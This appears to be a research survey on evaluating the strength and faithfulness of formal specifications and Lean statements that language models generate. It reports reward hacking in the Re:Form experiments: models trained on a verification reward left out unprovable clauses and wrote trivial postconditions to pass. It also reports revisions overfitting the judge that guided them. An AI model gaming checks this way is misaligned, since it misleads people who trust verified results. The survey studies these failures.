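| Reference: if `found` is true, some object matches | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/8 |
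| After training with a reward for superiority: also, if the object at the start matches, `found` is true | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5/8 |
| After training with a reward for spectests: `found` is true exactly when some object matches | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8/8 |

All three specifications count as superior, since the reference implies itself and the other two only add to it. A reward for superiority gives them the same score, so it does not push training toward the last one. The score of 5/8 also depends on the test suite. If no test had placed the match later in the list, the specification in the middle row would have received a full score.

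This example shows that specifications can permit obvious errors even when the spec superiority rate is high. It is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often references are this weak.

### Faulty copies of the program

Another approach changes the program instead of its outputs. A mutant is a deliberately faulty copy of the program, usually with one small change. If the mutant still satisfies the specification, the specification does not rule out that fault.

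The loop in Max goes through the array and sets `m`, its current result, to `a[i]` whenever `a[i] >= m`. The next table lists five possible changes and shows whether the weak and full specifications detect each one.

| Change | Effect | Weak specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<=` | returns the smallest element | detects | detects |
| The loop stops one element early | misses a maximum in last place | detects | detects |
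| `a[i] + 1` replaces `a[i]` in the update | returns the maximum plus 1 | misses | detects |
| An empty array gives 0 instead of −1 | wrong only for the empty array | misses | detects |
| `>=` becomes `>` | none | cannot detect | cannot detect |

The last change replaces `m` with an equal value, so it produces an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original. If a tool failed to remove this mutant, even the full specification would score only 4 out of 5. The weak specification detects two of the four real faults.

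Hardware engineers faced a similar problem in the late 1990s with model checking, which tests whether a circuit design satisfies a formula in every state it can reach. The formula "every request is eventually acknowledged" holds in a design that never sends a request. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) called this a vacuous pass and presented an automatic way to detect it. In this example, one can replace "acknowledged" with "false" and rerun the check. If the formula still holds, the design never sends a request, so the acknowledgement did not affect the result. The researchers reported that about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

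Unlike vacuity detection, which alters the formula, mutation alters the program. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) used faulty programs to evaluate language models in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They counted a postcondition as correct if it held whenever a correct program ran on the tests, and measured its completeness by how many faulty programs it caught. They found the generated postconditions were generally correct and could distinguish faulty code from correct code.

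These metrics run the postcondition as an assertion, but some specifications in Dafny and similar languages cannot run. Lahiri's 2024 paper adapts the method by giving the verifier a fixed input and output in place of the program's body, then checking whether the specification permits that pair. A good specification should accept correct outputs and reject altered ones. This is close to a spectest, except that the verifier checks the pair by proof.

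### FormalBench

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, apply mutation on a larger scale. Their benchmark, FormalBench, has 700 short Java programs that they checked by hand. Models write specifications in the Java Modeling Language (JML), and the OpenJML verifier checks them against the programs. The completeness score is the share of mutants that violate the specification.

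The next table gives results for five of the models. For the "with examples" columns, the prompt also contained instructions on JML syntax and two worked examples.

| Model | Verified, basic prompt | Mutants detected | Verified, with examples | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% | 62.3% | 12.6% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 80.4% | 13.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 91.2% | 14.7% | 82.6% |
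| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 89.6% | 15.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 10.0% | 83.5% | 11.7% | 88.7% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the verification rate for all 14 models, but completeness fell for 12 of them. The drop could reflect the conflict between validity and strength that theory predicts, but it could also come from a change in which programs are scored, because the completeness score seems to cover only specifications that verified. In the most extreme case, CodeLlama's specifications verified for 0.1% of the programs with the basic prompt, or about one program, and its completeness score was 100%. With examples, they verified for 5.3% and completeness fell to 60.3%.

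Verification rate and completeness do not have to conflict. A more detailed prompt that led GPT-4o through the task in steps raised its verification rate to 15.0% and its completeness to 86.4%, both higher than with either of the other prompts. For o3-mini, a setting that allowed more reasoning raised completeness from 83.5% to 97.2%, while the verification rate hardly changed (10.0% to 10.6%).

Le-Cong and colleagues compared their score with human judgement on 20 generated specifications. The eight that annotators called complete detected 91% of mutants on average, compared with 77% for the 12 called incomplete. When annotators chose the more complete of two specifications, the score mostly matched their choice (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.72). The score is therefore useful for ranking specifications, but one that detects three-quarters of the mutants can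 still be incomplete. GPT-4o's 80.4% with the basic prompt is closer to the average for incomplete specifications.

The researchers used a filter to remove equivalent mutants, and in a manual check of 20 programs they found only 3 among 232 mutants. A more serious concern is that the mutants may not resemble real faults. The tool creates them with fixed rules, and many rule-based changes break a program so badly that even a loose specification rejects it. Loop invariants, conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop, can also inflate the score. If the verifier checks a mutant against the original invariants, one may fail even though the postcondition is too weak to detect the fault.

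### Spec-Harness and the gap behind high pass rates

*VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion on many of the same programs. In one example, a model specified a method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The postcondition required only that a lower-case letter give some upper-case letter, so it permitted "Q" as the result for "a". It did not restrict the result for an upper-case letter. The precondition also excluded digits, although the method handles them correctly. OpenJML accepted the specification without errors.

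Their evaluation tool, Spec-Harness, calculates four scores:

| Score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | correct outputs that the postcondition accepts |
| Postcondition completeness | altered outputs that the postcondition rejects |
| Precondition correctness | valid inputs that the precondition accepts |
| Precondition completeness | invalid inputs that the precondition rejects |

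Like Lahiri's method, Spec-Harness replaces the program's body with fixed values and uses the verifier to check them. It alters outputs using simple rules, such as adding a small amount to a number or deleting an element from an array. A specification counts as "meaningfully verified" if it passes OpenJML and scores at least 0.5 on both postcondition correctness and postcondition completeness.

Misu and colleagues tested six language models with 11 prompts, along with two older tools that do not use language models. One of these, Houdini, generates a large set of candidate conditions from templates and deletes every condition that the verifier disproves. On SpecGenBench, a set of 120 Java tasks, 86% of Houdini's specifications verified, more than for any language model, but only 2% were meaningfully verified. On 662 programs from FormalBench, 54% verified and none were meaningfully verified.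 Houdini involves no training, so its results show what can happen when a verifier is the only filter, although its limited templates also contribute to the low rates of meaningful verification.

The language models did better, but the gap was still large. With the prompts from SpecGen, an earlier system for writing JML specifications, 54% of specifications verified on SpecGenBench and 24% were meaningfully verified. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 50% on this benchmark. On the FormalBench programs, no model exceeded 11%.

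The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper describes the meaningfully verified rate as a share of all tasks in one place and as a share of verified tasks in another. If the second description is right, the 24% figure amounts to only about 13% of all tasks. These results are also hard to compare with the mutant scores from Le-Cong and colleagues, because the models, faults and averaging methods all differ.

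The 0.5 threshold is lenient in some ways. Suppose Spec-Harness made two wrong outputs from each correct output of Max by adding 1 and subtracting 1. On non-empty arrays, the weak specification would reject the smaller one and accept the larger, so its completeness would be exactly 0.5 and it would count as meaningfully verified. The two postcondition scores also ignore the precondition. A specification with `requires false` and an exact postcondition would verify and get perfect scores on both, and only the precondition scores would reveal the problem.

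Solver failures can also distort the scores. If the verifier cannot decide whether a postcondition permits a pair, and Spec-Harness treats the missing proof as a rejection, the failure lowers the correctness score when the output is correct and raises the completeness score when the output has been altered. The symbolic form of spectests avoids this bias because Dafny must prove that the specification rejects the altered output.

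The VeriAct system gives the Spec-Harness scores to a language model as feedback and lets it revise the specification. With GPT-4o, it improved the meaningfully verified rate by 5% on SpecGenBench and 12% on FormalBench over the best optimized prompts. Most of the useful revisions tightened a specification that verified but was too loose. However, Spec-Harness both guided the revisions and measured the result, so part of the improvement may come from fitting that measure.

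### Tests that expose faults

Validity and strength can also conflict when a model writes tests instead of specifications. A unit test consists of an input and an expected output. It is valid if the expected output is right, and informative if it exposes faults. A test with the input [7] and the expected output 7 is valid, but it does not expose the fault in the mutant of Max that stops one element early, because the mutant also returns 7. The input [3,1,4,1,5] exposes the fault if the test expects 5.

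For Max, the right output is easy to find. For harder tasks, when an input exposes a subtle fault, its correct output is often hard to predict without a correct program to run. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) report this trade-off in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, which presents UTGen, a method for teaching models to write both the input and the expected output of a test. They measure how often the input exposes a fault, how often the expected output is right, and how often a single test does both. The combined measure matters most for debugging, because a test with a wrong expected output would also fail correct code.

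### Proofs that rule out every other result

A spectest rules out one wrong output at a time, but a proof can rule out all the wrong outputs for an input at once. In the January 2026 paper *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Dafny checks test assertions without running the code, and tests exposed incorrect postconditions from Claude. For example, a test could call Max on [3,1,4,1,5] and assert that the result is 5. Dafny uses only the specification of Max when it checks this call, so the proof can succeed only if the specification excludes every result except 5.

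The weak specification fails this test because it also permits 6 or 100. The stronger specification, which requires the result to be an element, passes. It would fail a second test that asserts −1 for the empty array, but the full specification would pass that test. As with the other measures, validity needs a separate check, because Dafny can prove any assertion after a call to a method with `ensures false`. An assertion can also be too strict. For example, a test that expects the common elements of two arrays in one order would fail a faithful specification that permits either order.

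Test assertions cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Proving that the code and the specification imply each other would cover all inputs. Ordinary verification shows that whatever the code returns satisfies the specification. The reverse proof shows that any result satisfying the specification is the one the code returns. If both proofs succeed, the specification allows exactly the results that the code returns. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of equivalence to score specifications without a reference. The reverse proof can be difficult for a solver, particularly when the code contains loops, so a failed proof doesn't necessarily mean that the specification is weak.

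A specification can be equivalent to the code even when the code is wrong. If a faulty Max returned the smallest element, a specification describing the smallest element would pass both proofs. Yan and colleagues suggest translating the user's request and the code into formal specifications independently, then proving the two equivalent. In this example, the request would lead to a specification of the largest element and the code to one of the smallest, so the proof would fail and reveal the bug. This works only if the translation of the request is faithful, which no proof about the code can establish.

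## Measuring whether a formal mathematical statement means what its source says

A measure of faithfulness has to compare a translated theorem with its source text or with another formal version. Most of this research uses Lean, where the most basic check is whether a model's translation compiles. It compiles only if every name refers to something that Lean or its main library, Mathlib, defines, and every operation applies to objects of the right type. Even a false statement can compile, because Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof and only gives a warning. If the model supplies a real proof, Lean also checks that the proof establishes the statement, but neither check compares the statement with its source.

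Suppose the source says that the cube of a negative integer is negative, and a model writes this:

```lean
theorem cube_neg (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 3 < 0 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In Lean, the natural numbers, ℕ, start at 0, so no `n` can satisfy the hypothesis `n < 0`. The proof on the second line uses only this contradiction, so it would also work if the conclusion were `n ^ 3 = 7`. The hypothesis has the same effect as the precondition `requires false` in a Dafny specification. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, would give the intended statement, and this proof would then fail.

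Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give two faulty versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. One omits "non-empty", which makes the theorem false, because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. The other swaps the quantifiers, so it says only that for every point y in the set there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is proved by taking x = y. Both versions compile. A failed proof attempt might reveal the missing hypothesis, but swapping the quantifiers makes the statement easier to prove, so a proof attempt is unlikely to reveal that error.

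### Why mutual implication is not enough

Proving that a generated statement and a trusted Lean version of the theorem imply each other does not show that they mean the same thing. A theorem has no open inputs, so it is either true or false, and any two true statements imply each other. A similar test works for program specifications because they can admit different input-output pairs.

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) note in *SemantEq* that one can prove "5 is prime" implies "the square root of 2 is irrational" by ignoring the first statement and proving the second directly. A test that counts two statements as equivalent whenever each can be proved from the other, by any proof, would therefore accept any theorem as a translation of any other, and it gets worse as provers improve. The researchers asked GPT 5.6 Sol to prove each statement from the other for 104 pairs that they had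 judged not equivalent. It succeeded for 45 pairs when the prompt set no conditions on the proof, and for 43 when the prompt asked for the shortest proof that compiled.

BEq, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a generated statement and its reference imply each other, and restricts how this can be proved. It first adds the reference to Lean as an assumed theorem. A search tool then looks for a library fact or assumption that proves the generated statement. If it finds none, a language model tries to write a proof using only eleven of Lean's proof commands, called tactics. BEq then repeats the test with the two statements swapped. It also checks whether each proof names the assumed theorem. BEq+, by Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies, so it always gives the same answer for the same pair of statements.

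Even with these restrictions, BEq+ wrongly accepted some pairs. In one, the reference was an exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook, which asks for a proof that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside two disjoint open sets, one for each. The generated statement was only that two closed sets are disjoint if their intersection is empty, which is the definition of "disjoint". BEq+ counted the exercise as derived from this statement because Mathlib already contains a theorem that proves the exercise directly. The proof script named the generated statement, but the finished proof that Lean checked did not use it.

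### SemantEq

SemantEq restricts the steps that may lead from one statement to the other. It allows four kinds:

- rearranging the logic, for example by swapping the two halves of an "and";
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- changing variables, for example by applying a claim about all x to a particular term;
- weakening, for example by dropping half of an "and".

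One chain of such steps must lead from the reference to the generated statement, and another must lead back. In one example, a competition problem asks for a proof that the average of 90 trigonometric terms has a certain value. One Lean version divides the whole sum by 90, and the other divides each term. Two library equations about division turn one version into the other. The chain leaves the trigonometric identity unchanged and never proves it.

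A program called SemantEq-Eval searches for these chains without a language model and then checks the ones it finds. For example, it does not treat "√2 is irrational" and "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4" as equivalent, because it can prove the extra claim without the reference. It also rejects proofs, like the one for `cube_neg`, that get their conclusion from contradictory hypotheses.

The definition alone does not fully solve the problem. Some library equations hold only under certain conditions, and the definition allows any library theorem to be used to prove those conditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a step could connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. SemantEq-Eval limits which facts it may use to prove the conditions, so the support for the method comes mainly from its test results.

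The main test uses ProofNetVerif, a set of generated statements that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the informal text. The next table covers 1,303 pairs, each containing a reference statement and a generated one, first with the published labels and then with labels that Li and colleagues revised.

| Labels | Measure | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | BEq+ | 8 of 832 (1.0%) | 241 of 471 (51%) |
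| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 0 of 832 | 229 of 471 (49%) |
| Revised | BEq+ | 10 of 934 (1.1%) | 141 of 369 (38%) |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 0 of 934 | 127 of 369 (34%) |

Both measures accept few unfaithful translations but reject many faithful ones. The rejection rates look better with the revised labels, but those labels are not independent of SemantEq. The researchers reviewed only pairs with a positive label and changed 102 of them to negative. They reviewed 88 of these because SemantEq's own programs had not accepted the pair, although a person made each final decision. With the published labels, SemantEq-Eval accepts only 12 more faithful statements than BEq+.

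Some of SemantEq's apparent errors arise because the published labels measure faithfulness to the source text, while SemantEq checks equivalence to a reference statement. For example, one Rudin exercise concerns ordered sets in which any two elements are comparable, but the reference covers a wider class of orders. A generated statement that follows the book is faithful to the text but weaker than the reference, so SemantEq correctly marks the two as different.

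The low rates of false acceptance may not hold for statements that are harder to judge. On 100 non-equivalent pairs the researchers chose to challenge the measures, BEq+ accepted 54, including all four with contradictory hypotheses, while SemantEq-Eval accepted none. The comparison disadvantages BEq+ because the set deliberately includes all ten pairs it had wrongly accepted in the main test. These errors still matter if BEq+ is used as a training reward, because a model could learn to produce the kinds of statement that BEq+ wrongly accepts.

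To reduce false rejections, Li and colleagues also let GPT 5.6 Sol write the proofs and used a second program to check that each proof consisted of permitted steps, with a few recorded exceptions. With the best prompt, this combination accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, while SemantEq-Eval accepted 266. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, but 88 of those had been chosen for relabelling partly because this same program had not accepted them. The result is therefore weak evidence of its rate of false acceptance. A better test would include the 832 pairs that the original annotators had labelled unfaithful.

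All these measures need a trusted reference. Public collections contain misstated problems, and a translation that repeats a mistake will pass. Most new mathematics has no formal reference.

### Model judges and back-translation

Without a reference, the simplest option is to show a language model the source and the Lean statement and ask whether they mean the same thing. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested several such judges on 200 items from graduate textbooks. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote the Lean statements, all of which compiled, and people labelled whether each one matched its source. The table shows the judges' accuracy on these items and on two older benchmarks with easier mathematics.

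| Judge | Graduate definitions | Graduate statements | ConsistencyCheck | CriticLeanBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 68% | 56% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| CriticLean 32B | 80% | 75% | 82.6% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt from ReForm | 76% | 61% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| gpt-5.2, tuned prompt | 86% | 80% | 82.1% | 79.0% |

ReForm, a project on translating mathematics into Lean, is unrelated to the Dafny project Re:Form. The researchers chose the 200 items to make the two labels more evenly balanced, so CriticLean 14B's 56% accuracy on statements may be little better than guessing. The prompt for gpt-5.2 contained examples from the same textbook collection, which may explain part of its lead. Accuracy also does not show whether a judge tends to accept bad translations or reject good ones. According to Li and colleagues, FormalRx, a judge from July 2026, also predicts the type and location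 of an error and suggests a correction.

In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) built a judge into a system that writes Lean statements. A language model drafts a statement, and another step revises it using Lean's error messages and the judge's criticism. The judge agreed with three human annotators on 71.1% of 45 drafts, a sample with many subtle errors. It did better on larger public sets, with 85.7% accuracy on 859 items from ConsistencyCheck and 88.8% on the 3,752 pairs of ProofNetVerif.

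A judge's score becomes less reliable once a system revises its output to satisfy that judge. In one experiment, Sage formalized 300 competition problems with access to their solutions. With feedback from Lean alone, 74.7% of its statements compiled and satisfied the built-in judge, and 75.0% compiled and satisfied an independent judge, Gemma4-31B. When the built-in judge also gave feedback, the first figure rose to 93.7%, but the second rose only to 77.3%. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore limited to the judge that guided the revisions.

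Back-translation compares two English texts instead. A model translates the Lean statement into English, and the translation is compared with the source, either by a model or with a similarity score. A dropped hypothesis should then show up as a missing phrase. But if the theorem is famous, the translating model may give its usual statement rather than translate the Lean, which would hide the error. In Mohammad and Sheikh's test, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of faithful statements, back-translation detected 58.9% of the unfaithful ones and a model judge detected 63.3%. Li and colleagues cite a study that found large disagreements between a back-translation judge and manual review on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems.

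### Round-trip checking

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds another step so that a solver can make the comparison. A model formalizes the source, translates the result back into English, and formalizes that English text. The solver checks whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. If they aren't, a model tries to identify the step that caused the difference, and the system repairs that step and reruns the later ones.

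The researchers tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, not on mathematics. The formulas for these rules contain terms, such as a vehicle's speed, whose values the solver can choose freely, so two rules are equivalent only if they impose the same conditions in every case. Any two true theorems are equivalent, so a version for Lean theorems would need a restricted comparison such as SemantEq.

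Before any repair, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the area of law and the model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2). One of the researchers, trained in formal methods, then judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without seeing the solver's verdict. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four had only minor errors. With so few rules, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

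Many faithful formalizations fail because an error in the second or third step makes the two formal versions differ even if the first one is right. More seriously, an unfaithful formalization can pass. Suppose a rule permits a manoeuvre only under two conditions and the first formalization drops one of them. An accurate English translation will contain only the remaining condition, and so will an accurate second formalization. The two formal versions then agree, and the check misses the omission. The paper acknowledges this limitation and uses a separate language model to compare the English texts. That model flagged about 16% of the rules that passed as unrelated to the original or contradicting it.

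### Testing a statement's consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh's method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, checks a formal statement by testing what follows from it. A language model writes test statements called probes, some of which should follow from the source and some of which should not. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the system discards those that do not compile. Lean's automatic tactics then have 30 seconds to prove that the formal statement implies each probe. The score is the weighted share of probes that behave as expected. The system accepts a statement with a score of at least 0.93, rejects one below 0.78, and refers the rest to a person.

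For example, suppose the source says that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the generated statement leaves out "closed". One probe is the claim that 1/x is uniformly continuous on (0, 1). This claim is false and does not follow from the source, but it does follow from the generated statement. If Lean proves that the generated statement implies the claim, the proof exposes the missing hypothesis.

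The printed procedure cannot, in principle, detect a true statement that is too weak, such as the trivial version of the maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped. Every probe that follows from the real theorem is true, so the trivial version implies it too. The procedure reports a missing consequence only if Lean refutes that implication, which can't happen here. Probes that should not follow don't help either, because any probe that the trivial version implies must be true, and the real theorem then implies it as well. The problem arises because the paper defines faithfulness as provable equivalence. Lean's 30-second limit may hide the problem in practice, because the tactics will not find every proof, but a stronger prover would make it worse.

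The reported results are nevertheless good. On pairs with errors the researchers introduced by fixed rules, the method detected 89.6% of unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. The paper's abstract gives 41.2% as the detection rate for checking whether a statement compiles, but in the results table that check detected only 11.4%, and 41.2% is the rate for testing whether Lean can prove the statement. On another 384 pairs, in which a model had written the Lean statements, the method agreed with expert labels almost as closely as the two experts agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.77 versus 0.81), while a model judge reached 0.58. The results are broken down by type of error but not by whether the generated statement was true, so they do not show how often the method catches a true but trivial statement.

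One of the paper's examples also casts doubt on its analysis. The source says that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, and the generated statement says the same about monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. The method accepted this statement, and the paper describes the difference as one of convention. But the monoid version is false. A counterexample is the map that sends 0 to 0 and every positive whole number to 1, with addition on the whole numbers and "take the larger" on {0, 1}. It respects both operations and sends only 0 to 0, but it isn't injective because it sends both 1 and 2 to 1.

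Mohammad and Sheikh also use the score to choose among several translations of the same source. They report that choosing from four candidates cut the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.4% to 10.3%, a 47% reduction. They do not name the model that wrote the translations or say who or what judged the selected ones. If the same score both selected and judged them, the comparison would be circular.

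### The gap in current systems

The next table shows how often single attempts compiled, and how often they both compiled and passed a model judge's check. MathAtlas contains about 33,000 statements and 10,000 definitions from 103 graduate textbooks. The other problems come from mathematics competitions, and the models did not see the solutions to these.

| Model | Material | Compiles | Compiles and judged faithful | Judge |
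|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina Autoformalizer 7B | MathAtlas statements | 27.3% | 2.3% | CriticLean 32B |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 32B | MathAtlas statements | 23.2% | 7.1% | CriticLean 32B |
| ReForm 8B | MathAtlas statements | 19.0% | 9.8% | CriticLean 32B |
| gpt-oss-120b, best prompt | MathAtlas definitions | 28.5% | 16.7% | CriticLean 32B |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 700 of the hardest MathAtlas items | 14.6% | 2.6% | CriticLean 32B |
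| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 32B | 300 OMNI-MATH problems | 74.0% | 26.7% | Gemma4-31B |
| Qwen3.6-27B, single pass | 300 OMNI-MATH problems | 73.0% | 40.0% | Gemma4-31B |
| Qwen3.6-27B within Sage | 300 OMNI-MATH problems | 94.7% | 50.3% | Gemma4-31B |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 32B | 223 Olympiad problems with existing Lean versions | 76.7% | 37.2% | Gemma4-31B |
| Qwen3.6-27B within Sage | 223 Olympiad problems with existing Lean versions | 94.2% | 61.4% | Gemma4-31B |

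Compile rates are a poor guide to which model is best. Among the six fine-tuned models that Patel and colleagues tested on statements, Kimina's output compiled most often but ranked fifth for correctness, while ReForm's ranked fifth for compiling and first for correctness. The figures also depend heavily on the material and the judge. Goedel-Formalizer's rate of correct output ranges from 7.1% to 37.2% in the table. On 175 Olympiad problems without an existing Lean version, its rate fell to 10.3%, while Sage's remained at 60.0%.

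The size of the gap is uncertain because the judges make errors. CriticLean 32B accepted only 8.4% of Kimina's compiling statements, so it can't have wrongly accepted more than that share. But it may have rejected many faithful ones, which would make the real gap smaller.

The compile rate can rise without reducing the share of compiling statements that are faithful. When Sage had access to solutions, feedback from Lean alone raised the share of statements that compiled from 68.0% to 95.0%. The share that also satisfied the independent judge rose from 52.7% to 75.0%, so about 78% of compiling statements were faithful both before and after. The results for gpt-oss-120b on MathAtlas were mixed. For definitions, a better prompt with graduate-level examples raised both the compile rate and the faithful share of compiling output. For statements, it raised the compile rate from 14.3% to 21.7%,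 but the faithful share fell from 47.6% to 35.9%. Harder statements beginning to compile could explain part of that fall.

Many competition problems are also difficult to formalize because they ask a question, and a theorem has to make a claim. A model that isn't given the solution can guess the answer and state it as a theorem, or it can state only that an answer exists. On OMNI-MATH, Hirtz and colleagues found guessed answers in 70.9% of the statements from a one-step version of their system, compared with 2.7% for Sage. The judge, Gemma4-31B, still scored the one-step version higher, at 55.3% to 50.3%. The researchers attribute this to bias in the judge, because 76.8% of the Sage statements it rejected asserted only that an answer exists.

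Some of those rejections may be right, however. Take the problem "determine all pairs of integers with x³ + y³ = (x + y)²". A literal version could say only that there is a set containing exactly the pairs that satisfy the equation. This can be proved by defining the set as all such pairs, without finding any of them. Hirtz and colleagues describe this weakness, and Sage is meant to avoid such statements where possible. But they call the judge's score a lower bound on Sage's faithfulness, which would be justified only if the judge had made no false acceptances.

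## Training experiments in which the model writes program specifications

Two projects have trained models to write Dafny specifications for finished code, varying how the reward treats the specification's strength. Re:Form, by Yan and colleagues, compared a reward for verification alone with one that also required the specification to be at least as strong as a reference. SpecRL, by Huang and colleagues, reused Re:Form's data and starting models and tested a graded reward based on spectests. Both found that rewarding strength helped, but they got very different results when they used a reference to judge strength.

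### How Re:Form built its data and rewards

Very little Dafny code is public. After cleaning everything they could find online, Yan and colleagues had about 1,200 programs, so they used a language model to translate Python programs into Dafny. In a trial of eight commercial models on 100 samples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 55, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came second with 45. They therefore used Claude to write the specifications for the final collection of 20,000 programs.

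Claude first translated the Python code into Dafny without specifications, then added specifications to the main method, and finally to the other methods. Dafny checked the program after each step. If the check failed, Claude received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times. The specifications that passed became the references. Loosening or deleting a failing clause can make the check pass, so this process may itself have favoured weak specifications.

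The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, on 3,000 of the programs (an appendix gives the number as 5,000). Reinforcement learning then used another 4,500 programs, and another 512 were used for testing. The models received code without annotations and reproduced the whole program with a specification and loop invariants added, without writing out any reasoning first.

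Reinforcement learning used GRPO with four outputs per program and combined up to three rewards:

- **Syntax reward:** the output compiles.
- **Verification reward:** Dafny proves that the code satisfies the generated specification.
- **Subset reward:** Dafny proves that the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference.

Some runs used only the first two rewards, and others used all three. The next table compares the results of these runs and of supervised training on the 512 test programs, with one attempt per program. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference, so the columns with that label give the spec superiority rate.

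| Model size | Supervised: verified | Strong | Verification reward: verified | Strong | With subset reward: verified | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 18.0% | 92.8% | 20.7% | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 1.5B | 41.6% | 22.1% | 86.0% | 27.0% | 72.4% | 40.4% |
| 3B | 48.0% | 26.6% | 85.2% | 30.7% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 7B | 53.3% | 27.9% | 89.1% | 30.7% | 78.1% | 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 34.2% | 92.6% | 37.3% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

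### More passes, but few more strong specifications

For the 3B model, the verification reward raised the number of test programs that verified from about 246 to 436, but the number with a strong specification rose only from about 136 to 157. Adding the subset reward lowered the number that verified to 384 and raised the number with a strong specification to 229.

Yan and colleagues report that the spec superiority rate kept falling during training with the verification reward alone, and that adding the subset reward stopped the fall. In the table, however, the model trained with the verification reward alone has a slightly higher rate at every size than the supervised model it started from. Both results could be right if the rate rose early in training and then fell part of the way back.

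The decline is much clearer among the specifications that passed. Assuming all the strong specifications verified, they made up 55% of the supervised 3B model's verified output, 36% after training for verification alone, and 60% after training with the subset reward. At the other sizes, training for verification alone also cut the share, from just over half to between 22% and 40%.

On balance, training for verification alone turned failures into weak passes without reducing the total number of strong specifications, a milder effect than a complete drift to vacuous output. The table gives only totals, so some programs may have lost a strong specification while others gained one.

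The smallest model's results fit the theory best. A model that often gets clauses wrong has more to gain from leaving them out, and the smallest model had the lowest verification rate before reinforcement learning. After training for verification alone, it had the highest, at 92.8%. It also had the lowest spec superiority rate.

The subset reward lowered the verification rate by an amount that varied with model size, although Yan and colleagues describe the drop as slight. Compared with training on the verification reward alone, the rate was 7 percentage points lower at 14B, 10 points lower at 3B and 27 points lower at 0.5B. Every model trained with the subset reward still beat its supervised starting point on both measures.

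A third set of runs added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and a bonus for varied output. These changes lowered both rates for single attempts at every model size, but with the 3B model they raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would be strong. The bonus also made training unstable. Training collapsed after about 100 steps, and about 80% of outputs continued after the program was complete.

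### What the weak specifications look like

According to Yan and colleagues, the model exploited the verification reward in two ways: it left out clauses that Dafny could not prove, and it wrote trivial ones that Dafny could. One of their examples is a constructor that sets up a game board with nine cells. The following lines are from its specification:

```dafny
ensures -1.111 == -1.111
ensures 500 <= 5000
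ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures 123 > 122
```

None of the specification's 15 postconditions mentions the board. One is false as printed, although the paper calls all 15 trivially true. It requires u + v to differ from u + v for certain numbers, so Dafny should reject the constructor.

In another example, a method converts a list of numbers and operators into reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after its operands. One postcondition is that every item in the result is a number "or true", which holds for any item. Another is that the length of the result is at least zero. A filter that searched only for the text `ensures true` would miss both.

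Weak specifications can also look reasonable. The model trained for verification alone wrote one for the method that finds a princess in a square grid. It requires only that each coordinate of the result lie between −1 and n − 1, where n is the width of the grid. This rules out positions beyond the edge but permits any square in the grid, whether or not the princess is there.

In the version of their paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Yan and colleagues also analyse 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the subset reward. They classify 60 of the specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and only 4 as trivial. The sample does not include the model trained for verification alone, so it can't show how often that model wrote trivial specifications.

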